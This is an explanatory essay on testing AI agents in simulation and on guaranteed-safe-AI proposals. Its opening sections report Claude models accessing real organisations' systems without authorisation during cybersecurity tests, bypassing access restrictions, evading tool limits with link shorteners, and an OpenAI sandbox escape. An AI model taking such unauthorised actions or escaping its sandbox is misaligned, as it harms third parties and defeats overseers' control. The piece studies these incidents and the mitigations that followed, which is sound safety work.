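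### Software agents in evaluation and use

The most serious incidents that Anthropic has reported happened during evaluation, when developers test what a model can do. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Their instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but an error had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the error arose from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

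Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for similar cases in about 481 million records, including some from reinforcement learning. An automatic scan selected 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. The institute ran the model without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so this rate does not apply to ordinary use.

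Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers less severe behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world effects to be minimal. The company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

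Testing software agents on an offline copy of the web removes a hazard but makes the evaluations less faithful. Many agents use the live web in deployment, and an offline copy can't fully show how they will treat real websites. With live access, though, a developer can't always undo a failed test, because deleting the sandbox doesn't withdraw a form that someone has already received.

In the cybersecurity incidents, part of the problem was the models' belief about whether their environment was real. Anthropic's preliminary analysis suggests that the models may have explained away evidence that the internet was real because they had been told it was not. Most sim-to-real failures occur when a policy meets conditions that its simulator left out, but here a model may have acted on real systems as if they were part of a simulator, where attacks do no harm.

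The company now advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet", which still applies if the isolation fails, instead of "You do not have internet access", which would then be false. It also advises them to check that every task is solvable, because agents often look for ways around impossible tasks. Its other measures include stronger sandboxes and a monitor that can stop an action before it happens. Stronger sandboxes matter even without a configuration error, since OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped a sealed sandbox during an evaluation by exploiting an unknown software flaw.

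### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues would extend the combination of known risks and a model of the environment to AI in general. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it will not.

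For the cart, the world model is the rules for x and v, the specification is that x must stay below 10, and the verifier is the backward computation that finds the 36 safe states. A more general system would need a far more ambitious world model and specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models from no model at all to models verified against the laws of physics, with a learned simulator that nobody can interpret in between. Their highest level of specification would encode everything people might want in every situation.

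Some researchers argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for powerful AI, because testers may miss a serious failure. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day. A proof can cover cases that nobody has tested, provided the world model is right.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) makes the main objection, that mathematical proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Formal verification of the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars ruled out certain faults in the program, but not a broken transistor or a failed landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

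Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the necessary models soon. He argues that to predict exactly how a new virus would affect a person, researchers would have to simulate a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a developer who proves an AI is safe according to a world model still has to convince others that the model matches reality.

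*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without giving the temperature or simulating every molecule. The model should include every way the real system might behave, even if it also includes some that never occur. A monitor can then compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a fallback policy if they differ. The guarantee can also cover only a short period, after which the system must pass another check or shut down.

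Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also show that if a model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 37% after 1,000 steps. To raise it to 99%, ε must be about 0.00001.

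This reply is convincing when a broad prediction still leaves useful actions available. A cautious estimate of braking distance, for example, only makes the cart slow down earlier. But a model that allows for too much can leave no safe action, as with the wind that could push even a stationary cart. Similarly, if a software agent's world model had to allow for everything a stranger might do with a piece of text, there might be no text the agent could safely send. The fallback policy also needs a safe state to return to, such as the cart at a stop, and a software agent may lack one because it can't recall a message that someone has read.

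Dickson's objection is therefore strongest for agents that deal with people and open networks, and weaker for machines with measurable limits. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that collision-avoidance controllers and others already use formal specifications.

In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on this approach. The verifier has since become less of an obstacle, because AI systems can now write very long computer-checked proofs. But a proof checker can't detect a hazard missing from the world model or determine whether a specification captures what people mean by harm. As of December 2026, no developer has published a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose AI system. The measures that Anthropic adopted after the 2026 incidents (isolation, monitoring and human review) reduce risk without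 providing such a guarantee.

The four applications already have parts of the scheme, but to very different degrees:

| Application | Knowledge of the risks | Simulator's fidelity and repeatability | Learned in simulation | Result in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion plasma | Operating limits known in advance | Good physics with known weak regions; repeatable in principle | Control of 19 coils at once | Typical errors of 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 cm in the main TCV test; steady errors in a later rotation test |
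| Insulin dosing | Detailed risk scores, but needs vary between people and days | Accepted in place of some animal trials; repeatable with a fixed seed | Time with low glucose cut from 4,610 days to 6 | Average glucose down from 200 to 155 mg/dL in 16 patients, with no severe hypoglycaemia |
| Driving | Collisions easy to define, human behaviour hard to predict | Fast simulators simplify; CARLA is more detailed but not fully repeatable | More than 3 million simulated km between incidents | No road record for Gigaflow's policy; 85% fewer serious-injury crashes for Waymo's separate system |
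| Software agents | Open-ended | Real software in a sandbox that developers can restore; no reset for the live internet | 57.4% of SWE-bench Verified problems solved by ROME | Unauthorised actions on real systems, in training at Alibaba and in evaluations and internal use at Anthropic |
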